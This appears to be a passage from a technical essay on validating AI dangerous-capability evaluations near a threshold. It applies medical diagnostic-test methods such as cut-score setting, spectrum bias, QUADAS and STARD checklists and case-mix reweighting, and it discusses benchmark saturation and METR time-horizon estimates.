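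An AI developer could meet the same requirements by publishing the standard error at the capability threshold, along with the expected rates of wrong verdicts for models slightly above and slightly below it. The usual confidence interval around a model's score is not enough because it describes the precision for that model, which may be far from the threshold. A benchmark may also be much less precise for this year's models than it was for last year's.

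### Choosing the cut score

Examiners also have to decide which score corresponds to the threshold. They can ask people who know the test-takers' real competence, such as teachers or supervisors, to assess it, and then look at how the test-takers scored.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges pick out people who are clearly competent and people who are clearly not. The cut score is the point where the two groups' score distributions cross, so a person with that score could equally well come from either group. Clear cases are easy for judges to identify and usually plentiful. Examiners can also see how far the groups overlap and move the cut score if one kind of error is worse than the other.

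The weakness of the method is a form of spectrum bias. Suppose the clear failers average 30 points, the clear passers average 70, and the two groups have the same size and spread. The curves cross at 50. If the judges had chosen stronger passers who averaged 90, the curves would cross at 60, and a person with 55 points would fail instead of passing, even though the job requires the same competence. The problem shrinks if the judges classify everyone, including people who are hard to classify, because the cut score then depends on test-takers close to the line.

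The borderline-group method uses only test-takers whom judges consider just about competent enough, and sets the cut score at their median score. This directly measures performance at the required level, and the strength of the best candidates doesn't affect it. But borderline people may be scarce. With 25 of them and a standard deviation of 10 points, the median has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Judges may also put people in the group because they don't know them well, and the scores will then be widely scattered.

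For a capability threshold, the borderline-group method is better in principle but much harder to carry out, because it needs models that a reference standard has placed near the threshold, and developers have hardly any. The contrasting-groups method needs only a weak model and a strong one. But if their scores are far apart, every cutoff between them separates the two models equally well, so the data give no reason to prefer a cutoff of 40% to one of 70%.

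Uncertainty about the cutoff also limits the value of a precise test. If the cutoff has a standard error of 0.3 on the ability scale, the combined error is 0.43 for the split test and 0.33 for the concentrated one. The concentrated test provides five times as much information but reduces the total error by only about a quarter.

### Benchmarks below the frontier

Many AI benchmarks are too easy to measure the newest models precisely. Zhou and colleagues fitted their four-parameter curve to the answers of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. This gap is at least as wide as the one in the split test. With a slope of 1.5 and no guessing, an item two units below a model's ability provides 18% of the information it would provide if its difficulty matched that ability,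 and an item three units below provides 4%.

Those figures may exaggerate the gap. When strong models fail an item, the four-parameter curve can fit the failure with either high difficulty or low feasibility, and 12 right-or-wrong answers per item are too few to tell which is correct. Some hard items may therefore look faulty. But the models tested are from the generation of DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5, and newer models are much more capable, so these benchmarks are even less useful for testing frontier models now.

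The choice of models also affected the results. Zhou and colleagues included four weak models because strong ones alone would have solved most items, leaving little evidence of how well the items discriminate. But an item can then get a steep slope just by separating weak models from strong ones, as with the discriminability scores for whole benchmarks.

New test items that challenge the best models are expensive to write. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model an item's power to discriminate as peaking where its difficulty equals the ability of the best models. That power falls in proportion to how far the item has leaked into training data or developers have optimised for it. They assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster with its difficulty, since few experts can write questions that the best models find hard. Under these assumptions, keeping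 a benchmark equally informative means continually replacing its items at increasing cost.

Items that every available model fails are also hard to calibrate. Their difficulty could be just above the models' ability or far above it, and a developer cannot tell which from the data. A developer can be sure that an item is at the right level only after models close to that level have tried it. Human results can help, but an item that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

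### Estimating ability from solved items

Developers may be able to extract more information from the items they already have. The record of how a model solved an item can contain signs of ability that a simple mark of "correct" leaves out. A team from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups tested this idea in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), published in October. (Saturation has become common: the paper cites a study that found signs of it in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.)

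The team simulated saturation with past models. For each half-year, they called an item saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict the ability of 16 newer models, using only transcripts in which those models had solved saturated items. They estimated the models' true ability by applying item response theory to the remaining, harder items. The tests covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

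The best method used a language model to judge which transcript in each pair showed more ability, then calibrated the results on older models of known ability. Its average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. That is a 5.3-fold reduction in squared error, but the typical error fell by a smaller factor, from about 1.2 units of ability to about 0.5.

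The baseline was also easy to beat. Every newer model had solved all the saturated items it was judged on, so the baseline gave each newer model the average ability of the older ones. Newer models tend to be better, so a forecast that continued the trend would have been harder to beat. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics.

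Much of the signal came from the models' written reasoning. When the team hid it, the squared error more than tripled in coding, science and cybersecurity. Companies often don't release the reasoning of their best models, but in a separate coding test with all reasoning hidden, the method still beat the baseline for each of six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

When the team repeated the test on earlier half-years, the method failed on a new kind of model. Early 2025 was the first half-year to include models that reason at length before answering, and the team had calibrated the judge on ordinary models from late 2024. In mathematics, the judge placed five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units below their measured ability. Hiding the reasoning text roughly halved the squared error but left it far above the error for ordinary models. An evaluator near a capability threshold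 should worry about this kind of mistake, in which a method calibrated on one case mix underestimates models that work differently.

### Too few long tasks

METR's best-known measurement puts AI agents and tasks on a scale of human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures on software tasks of various lengths, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is an item response theory model in which the logarithm of task length is the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon is the ability.

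In spring 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned on its own page at the time that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a developer had set a threshold at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had reached it.

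The suite had 228 tasks, but most were too short to add much information. Suppose an agent's odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then complete 98% of 15-minute tasks, and each would provide only 6% as much information as a 16-hour task. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the models of that time. By the information formula, 31 independent tasks of between 8 and 30 hours would locate a 16-hour horizon only to within a factor of two, or from about 8 to 33 hours.

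The published interval extends much higher, probably in part because the suite had no task longer than about 30 hours. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 35% of 30-hour tasks, and one with a 55-hour horizon would complete 65%, so a handful of such tasks is too few to distinguish them reliably. Under the same assumption, METR would need about 130 independent tasks of roughly the right length to reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

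Running the agent again on the same tasks is a poor substitute for testing it on new ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems. If repeated attempts were independent, a system's attempts at a task would all have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. A second attempt therefore mostly repeats the result of the first and provides less new evidence than a new task would.

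Claude Opus 4.6 had an even wider interval than Mythos Preview. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the long tasks more often have guessed rather than measured completion times.

The two intervals overlap almost completely, but the two models can still be compared. Both attempted much the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both estimates. This kind of shared error can leave a ranking or a trend intact, but it makes a comparison with a fixed threshold unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the same contrast when reanalysing the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation.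 But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%.

Time horizons also depend on the statistical model used to estimate them. In March, METR (2026) tried other reasonable statistical models and found that most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI systems, while often raising the 80% horizons. A developer who uses a time horizon as a threshold would have to fix the tasks, the required success rate and the statistical model in advance.

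### Harder tasks and the right scale

METR responded to the shortage by building harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

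Longer tasks extend the scale, but a doubling at the top may not mean the same as a doubling lower down. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that the relationship between difficulty and human time will be a straight line for longer tasks, and recommend plotting one against the other whenever someone adds tasks.

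The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks in the November tests. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This pattern matches METR's findings on Mythos 5.1, and it means that even a precise time horizon on programming tasks could lead to the wrong conclusion about automated AI research.

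Precision at the threshold is therefore only part of what an evaluation needs. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions about whether a scale measures what it is supposed to:

- Do the tasks represent the real work?
- Is one number for ability and one for difficulty enough?
- Does the unit, such as human time, mean the same thing across tasks?
- Does it predict which tasks an AI system will fail?
- Does a step of a given size mean the same all along the scale?

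Their own analysis addresses the last two and assumes favourable answers to the first three. On METR's software tasks, the time humans take predicts difficulty well overall. But METR found only a weak relationship in tasks that involve understanding video, so a time horizon for those tasks would mean little, however many of them it was based on.

The standard error reflects none of these issues. A thousand virology questions of the right difficulty would measure a borderline model's knowledge very precisely, but the developer would still need laboratory evidence to find out which score corresponds to the threshold.

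## Sampling borderline cases and adjusting for case mix

Researchers rarely know whether a model near a capability threshold is actually above or below it, and finding out for just one model may take a laboratory trial. So it makes sense to try a new evaluation on easy cases first, and move on to hard ones only if it passes.

### The order of studies

Sackett (2002), in *The architecture of diagnostic research*, follows BNP through this sequence as a test for left ventricular dysfunction, a weakness of the heart's main pumping chamber. Researchers at a British hospital measured a precursor of BNP in healthy people and in patients with known heart or blood-pressure problems, and found no overlap between the two ranges. A Belgian group chose the cutoff that best separated healthy people from patients with severe dysfunction, and the results again looked excellent. Another British team then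 tested 126 people whom family doctors had referred with suspected heart failure. About a third had the dysfunction, but BNP performed far less well, and the team concluded that routine testing was unlikely to improve diagnosis.

Sackett sees no harm in starting with extreme groups, as long as nobody claims that passing shows the test is useful in practice. Such a study is quick and cheap, and if the test fails, there is no need to pay for a bigger one. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate tests, 6 of which would work on borderline cases. All 6 pass the first check, and so do 7 of the other 14. The check has eliminated 7 bad tests, but only 6 of the 13 that passed would work on borderline cases.

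An evaluation may miss a very capable model because the model refuses to answer, just as the hook effect can make a blood test miss a very large tumour. Both faults can be fixed, so a developer should look for the cause of a failure before dropping the test.

*Phases of Biomarker Development for Early Detection of Cancer* (Pepe, Etzioni et al., 2001) divides the development of a cancer screening test into five phases. The last column of the table suggests a rough equivalent for AI evaluations.

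| Phase | Cancer screening | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare tumours with other tissue to find possible markers | Find tasks on which strong and weak models differ |
| 2 | Try a usable test on people with and without established cancer | Try the finished evaluation on clearly strong and clearly weak models |
| 3 | Test stored samples taken before diagnosis | Test saved copies of a model from before it crossed the threshold |
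| 4 | Screen people and investigate the positives | Test new models and investigate the positives |
| 5 | Find out whether screening reduces deaths | Find out whether acting on the results reduces harm |

Phase 3 studies include early, hard-to-detect cases. Pepe and Etzioni had taken part in such a study of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. At a cutoff that gave 5% of men without cancer a false positive, PSA detected about 80% of cancers at diagnosis, 60% two years earlier and 40% four years earlier. A phase 2 study would have measured only the 80% detection rate at diagnosis.

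In Phase 4, doctors can't ethically biopsy everyone who tests negative, so they don't know how many cancers the test missed and can't calculate its sensitivity. AI developers have the same problem when they give demanding assessments only to models that a quick benchmark could not clear. Since they are limited by cost rather than ethics, they could give the demanding assessments to a few cleared models too.

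### What QUADAS and STARD ask

People who review medical studies need to spot an unsuitable case mix. The first question on QUADAS, a 2003 checklist, was whether the patients in a study represented those who would have the test in practice. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues report in *Updating QUADAS* that this was one of the items reviewers had trouble scoring.

The next version, *QUADAS-2*, appeared in 2011 and has reviewers judge risk of bias and applicability separately. To judge the risk of bias, reviewers ask whether the researchers enrolled a consecutive or random sample, avoided a case-control design and avoided inappropriate exclusions. To judge applicability, they ask whether the patients differ from the intended ones in severity, other illnesses, setting or previous tests. A study of consecutive patients at a cancer hospital, for example, can have a low risk of bias but still be a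 poor guide to screening.

The guidance that accompanies *QUADAS-2* describes studies of a blood test for rheumatoid arthritis. Some enrolled consecutive patients, but only those with a confirmed diagnosis, and they found higher sensitivity than studies that included patients whose diagnosis was still in doubt. Enrolling consecutive patients therefore doesn't prevent bias if only clear cases are eligible. The guidance also warns that leaving out patients with obvious warning signs can make a test look worse than it is. An AI developer would make the same mistake by testing only borderline models and reporting the result as overall accuracy.

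QUADAS-3 followed in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it in place of *QUADAS-2*. Reviewers start by describing an ideal trial for their question, then judge each estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. Separate judgments are useful when a study reports one sensitivity for easy cases and another for hard ones, since the two may deserve different ratings.

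Such checklists identify weak studies but do not prevent them. *QUADAS-2* was already well established when *Non-coding RNAs as diagnostic biomarkers for preeclampsia* reviewed 40 studies of blood markers for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The reviewers rated the risk of bias in patient selection as high or unclear in 39 of them, mainly because the studies used case-control designs or did not enrol patients consecutively.

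STARD is a list of what researchers should report about a study of a medical test. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) has 30 items. Researchers should report the distribution of severity among people with the condition and the distribution of other diagnoses among people without it. They should also explain how they handled indeterminate results, how they chose the sample size and whether they planned any subgroup analyses in advance. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adapts the list for medical tests that use AI and still includes severity. But reporting has improved slowly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that the average study reported only 1.4 more of the items after the first STARD list came out in 2003.

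### Where borderline models can come from

A developer can find or create borderline cases in at least five ways. Each roughly orders the cases by ability, but finding where the threshold falls in that order requires a reference standard independent of the evaluation being checked.

| Source | What varies | What can supply the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | Amount of training | A realistic trial of the dangerous task, run on a few checkpoints |
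| Models of several sizes from one family | Number of parameters | The same trial, run on several sizes |
| Capped inference budgets | Time, text or attempts allowed for each task | The same trial, run under the same cap |
| Successive releases | Everything that changed between releases | Trials, and evidence from later public use |
| People of graded skill | Education and experience | Supervised practical work |

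Checkpoints are copies of a model that developers save during training, much as hospitals store old blood samples. If ability rises steadily, only a few checkpoints need the expensive trial. A developer with 15 checkpoints can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the point where ability crosses the threshold, and so on. Four trials are enough to place that point between two neighbouring checkpoints. The later trials are likely to be closest to the threshold, where the reference standard is least reliable, so they are the ones to repeat.

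Early checkpoints usually lack the final training that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. Unless the developer gives every checkpoint that same training, a low score may mean only that the model failed to follow the instructions.

Size is a less dependable guide to ability. Qwen3-8B was one of the smaller models Qian and colleagues tested, yet it came second of 11 on average. A developer who assumed it was below a threshold because larger models were near that threshold could easily be wrong.

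A developer can bring a strong model as close as it likes to the threshold for dangerous capability by capping the model's inference budget, the amount of computation it can use on a task. The model and its budget together then correspond to the patient in a medical study. A model that fails a dangerous task in ten minutes may succeed in ten hours, so a result for the capped version doesn't justify releasing the model without safeguards.

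Successive releases are the most natural borderline cases because they are what the developer has to judge. The reference standard may not be available until after the release decision, as with the months of public use METR considered for Claude Opus 4.6, but the developer can still use it to check the evaluation before the next release. Public use may not reveal an ability, though, if nobody tried to use it or if safeguards blocked those who did.

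People with different levels of skill, such as students, technicians and specialists, are much easier to recruit, and instructors can assess their practical work directly. Testing them shows whether a task separates levels of human skill and helps to set a threshold defined by comparison with people. Their results cannot be used to estimate the evaluation's sensitivity for models, because the same score can mean something different for a model, as with the virology questions.

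Two recent studies of graded series show what can go wrong. In the LASR Labs study of saturated benchmarks, the reference standard was a set of harder questions, which was independent of the transcripts the judge compared but did not test real-world ability. In Saha and Feizi's series of polished texts, some models evidently ignored the instruction to change little, so researchers have to measure the grade of what they produce rather than assume it matches the one they intended.

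### Holding back a strong model

Capping a strong model's budget is a convenient way to create a borderline case, but the capped model may fail for different reasons than a model that is naturally borderline. Suppose a dangerous task requires both expert knowledge and many hours of careful work. A strong model on a tight budget runs out of time, while a weaker model with a full budget fails because it lacks some of the knowledge.

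The two models would score very differently on a short knowledge quiz, because the cap hardly affects the quiz and the strong model would still score high. If the developer used capped models to validate the quiz, it would flag nearly all of them, whether they were just above or just below the line. Its sensitivity to borderline models would therefore look very high and its specificity very low, but neither figure would apply to naturally borderline models.

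Research on other kinds of model suggests that such errors can be large. The LASR Labs judge, calibrated on ordinary models, badly underrated reasoning models in mathematics. Nobody had held those models back, but they had acquired their ability in a different way from the calibration models.

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025) proposes plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and defining the model's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%. Irregular acknowledges that this single number loses some of the information in the curve.

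Suppose two models both have a 10% success rate at difficulty 2 on the scale from the previous section, but one model's curve has a slope of 1.5 and the other's has a slope of 3. The steeper curve might belong to a capped model that does well until tasks exceed its budget and then fails abruptly. At difficulty 1, the model with the gentler curve succeeds 33% of the time and the model with the steeper curve 69%. By Irregular's measure they have the same capability level, but an evaluation made of tasks at difficulty 1 could easily clear the model with the gentler curve and flag the other.

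Developers can test the objection by finding a few pairs of models, each with one capped and one naturally borderline model that do equally well in a realistic trial. They then give both models the evaluation they want to validate. With 200 questions, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap of more than 10 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the scores differ that much, capped models are unsuitable for measuring that evaluation's accuracy.

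The objection is weaker for checkpoints and smaller models, which do lack some of the ability. But the gaps in their ability may differ from those of a new model near the threshold. Similar error rates across checkpoints, smaller models and past releases are better evidence than an error rate from any one of these sources, because the three are unlikely to be unrepresentative in the same way.

### Reweighting the results

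Even a good collection of borderline cases will rarely have the same case mix as the decisions ahead. If the developer sorts the cases into strata by their distance from the line, it can correct for the difference:

Overall sensitivity = Σ (sensitivity in a stratum × share of positives in that stratum)

Each share is a fraction of the cases that truly have the condition. Specificity uses the same formula, with shares of the cases that do not have it.

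| Distance from the line | Sensitivity | Share in validation | Share in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.99 | 80% | 10% |
| Middle | 0.85 | 15% | 30% |
| Near | 0.60 | 5% | 60% |
| Overall sensitivity | | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The evaluation misses 5% of positives in the validation sample and 29% in the decisions, although its accuracy at each distance is the same in both. Nobody knows the future case mix exactly, so a developer should repeat the calculation for several plausible mixes. For example, if the decision shares were 30%, 30% and 40%, sensitivity would be 0.79.

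Reweighting removes the bias but can't make up for a shortage of borderline cases. Of the 200 positives in the validation mix, only 10 are near the line, yet they carry 60% of the weight in the reweighted estimate. As a result, the estimate of 0.71 has a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. If the developer had chosen 5 far cases, 52 middle ones and 143 near ones, the standard error would have been 2.9 points. The original mix would need more than 2,000 positives to match that precision.

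The most efficient plan gives each stratum a number of cases proportional to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is the stratum's share of the decisions and p is the test's sensitivity in that stratum. A developer won't know p beforehand but can use a rough guess. Pepe and colleagues note that weighting may be necessary when the selection of cases and controls distorts the mix, and *Recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations* includes advice on weighting for conditions that few patients have.

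### When reweighting fails

The formula cannot give an overall sensitivity if a stratum has no cases. If the developer has no near cases, the other two strata contribute 0.354, and the near stratum, with its 60% share, could add anything from 0 to 0.60. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 95%. Leaving out the empty stratum and rescaling the other shares would give 89%, but this assumes that near cases are as easy as the rest.

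Placing cases in the wrong stratum causes a less visible error. In the validation mix, middle cases outnumber near ones three to one. If the developer wrongly places a third of the middle cases in the near stratum, those cases will make up half of that stratum. The near stratum's apparent sensitivity will rise from 0.60 to 0.73, and the reweighted figure from 0.71 to 0.79. Placing cases by their scores on the evaluation itself would be worse, since a positive case that the evaluation scores far too low would not look borderline.

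Accuracy can also vary within a stratum. A sensitivity of 0.60 might be an average of 0.70 at the outer edge and 0.50 at the line. If the models in future decisions are crowded against the line, the reweighted figure for that stratum should be below 0.60.

Traits other than distance may also matter. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease whose positive likelihood ratio was 17.0 in people with systolic blood pressure up to 140 and 3.8 in people above that. In the French smear study, sensitivity was 95% in women who tested positive for human papillomavirus (HPV) and 64% in those who tested negative. But Elie and Coste found that, in ordinary readings, the setting affected accuracy even after they had allowed for HPV. Reweighting the two sensitivities by how many of a new clinic's patients have the virus could therefore still give the wrong figure if the clinic is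 of a different kind.

Sackett describes an extreme case involving tenderness in the lower right abdomen, a classic sign of appendicitis. In a study of more than 2,000 patients, the sign's specificity was 89% in primary care but only 16% on hospital wards. Its positive likelihood ratio fell from 8 in primary care to 1 on the wards, so it was useless there. Sackett's explanation is that the sign's diagnostic value was already "used up" because doctors had sent patients to hospital on the basis of it.

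Selection by tenderness can't be the whole explanation. If doctors had selected patients by tenderness alone, the odds of tenderness would have risen by the same factor in patients with and without appendicitis, so the diagnostic odds ratio would have stayed at about 40 and sensitivity would have risen to almost 100%. But the published figures imply a sensitivity of a little over 80% in both settings. Doctors probably sent many patients with appendicitis to hospital because of other symptoms, but sent patients without it mostly because they were tender.

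AI developers select models in a similar way when they use a quick benchmark to decide which ones to assess further. The selected models all have high benchmark scores, so those scores are of little use for telling which of them are dangerous. At the later stage, a developer should not count the benchmark as evidence again, or rely on an accuracy figure for it that was measured on a sample the benchmark had not already filtered.

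### A different case mix or a faulty test

When a test does worse in a new sample, the cases may be harder, or the test may be less informative than it was. For models that predict patients' risks, *External validity of risk models* (Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg, 2010) proposes separating these two explanations by comparing a model's performance in the new sample with benchmark values.

The first benchmark is the AUC the model would have with the new sample's case mix if its predicted risks were correct. Researchers keep the new patients and their predicted risks, but replace the real outcomes with simulated ones and calculate the AUC from those. A patient with a predicted risk of 30% has the outcome in 30% of the simulations. For the second benchmark, researchers refit the model to the real outcomes in the new sample to see how well the same predictors could do with the best possible weights.

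The AI judge described earlier had an AUC of 0.92 in a sample with a wide range of scores. In a sample with half the spread, its AUC should be 0.76 if each point still multiplies the odds of a fault by 7.4. Suppose the developer finds 0.70 instead. Case mix explains 0.16 of the total fall of 0.22. The other 0.06 suggests that the scores are less informative in the new sample, where each point multiplies the odds by only about 4.4.

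The benchmark accounts only for differences that affect the predictions. If the new answers contain subtler faults that the judge cannot detect, its scores will not reflect the extra difficulty, and the drop in performance will look like a fault in the judge. In one sense it is, but retraining the judge may not help if its input lacks the information needed to detect them.

In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies of clinical prediction models*, Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) added a check on how similar the development and validation samples are. Researchers fit a second model to predict which sample each patient came from. If its AUC is near 0.5, it can't distinguish the samples, so the validation study tests only whether the original result is reproducible. A high AUC means that the case mix differs, so the study tests whether the original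 model can be transported to other kinds of patient. Researchers can also compare the average and spread of the predicted risks in the two samples.

A developer could do the same with the answers it used to validate a judge and the answers the judge now has to mark. If a simple classifier can easily tell the two sets apart, good results on the first are weak evidence of how the judge will do on the second. This works for outputs because there are many of them, but five models are too few to fit such a classifier.

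### Five models are too few

Suppose an evaluation correctly flags 3 of 5 models just above a threshold. The estimated sensitivity for these models is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%. In the decision mix above, that range alone would allow an overall sensitivity anywhere from 44% to 92%. Even if the evaluation flagged all 5 models, the lower limit of the confidence interval for their sensitivity would be only 48%.

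To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 20 percentage points either way, a developer would need about 23 independent models near the line, and about 92 to estimate it to within 10 points. Running the same five models again would reduce only the random variation between runs.

Related models make matters worse because they tend to share mistakes. If each family contributes m models and the correlation between the evaluation's results for two members of a family is ρ, then n models carry about as much information as

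n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 checkpoints from a single training run are worth 1.9 independent models, and no number of checkpoints from that run could be worth more than 2. Twenty models from five families of four are worth 8. A developer would learn more from a few models from other companies than from dozens of extra checkpoints of its own.

Researchers can make better use of a small sample by using regression to fit a curve that relates the chance of a correct verdict to distance from the line and other traits, instead of calculating a separate sensitivity for each stratum. Elie and Coste recommend this approach over subgroup analysis, where the groups are often too small to be informative. Even with 355 women with abnormalities in their study, they warn that researchers must recruit the right range of patients. If nearly all the cases are far from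 the line, estimates near it depend on the curve's assumed shape.

### Reporting results by stratum

The following invented results are for models above a threshold. A full report would have a second table for models below it.

| Distance from the line | Models (families) | Correctly flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 20 (8) | 20 | 100% (83 to 100%) |
| Middle | 12 (5) | 10 | 83% (52 to 98%) |
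| Near | 5 (2) | 3 | 60% (15 to 95%) |

The pooled sensitivity is 89% (33 of 37), but with decision shares of 10%, 30% and 60% it falls to 71%. The intervals treat the models as independent, so the true uncertainty is wider, especially in the bottom row. Besides these figures, a validation report should state for each stratum:

- where the cases came from, and whether any were capped or partly trained
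- which reference standard established their true state, and whether the people who applied it knew the evaluation's result
- how the developer measured their distance from the line
- how many results were indeterminate
- which share of future decisions the developer expects to fall in the stratum, and why

The developer should also report whether they fixed the cutoffs and the boundaries between strata before seeing the results. Moving one missed model from the near stratum to the middle one would raise sensitivity in the near stratum from 60% to 75%. The table should include strata with no cases and leave their sensitivity blank.
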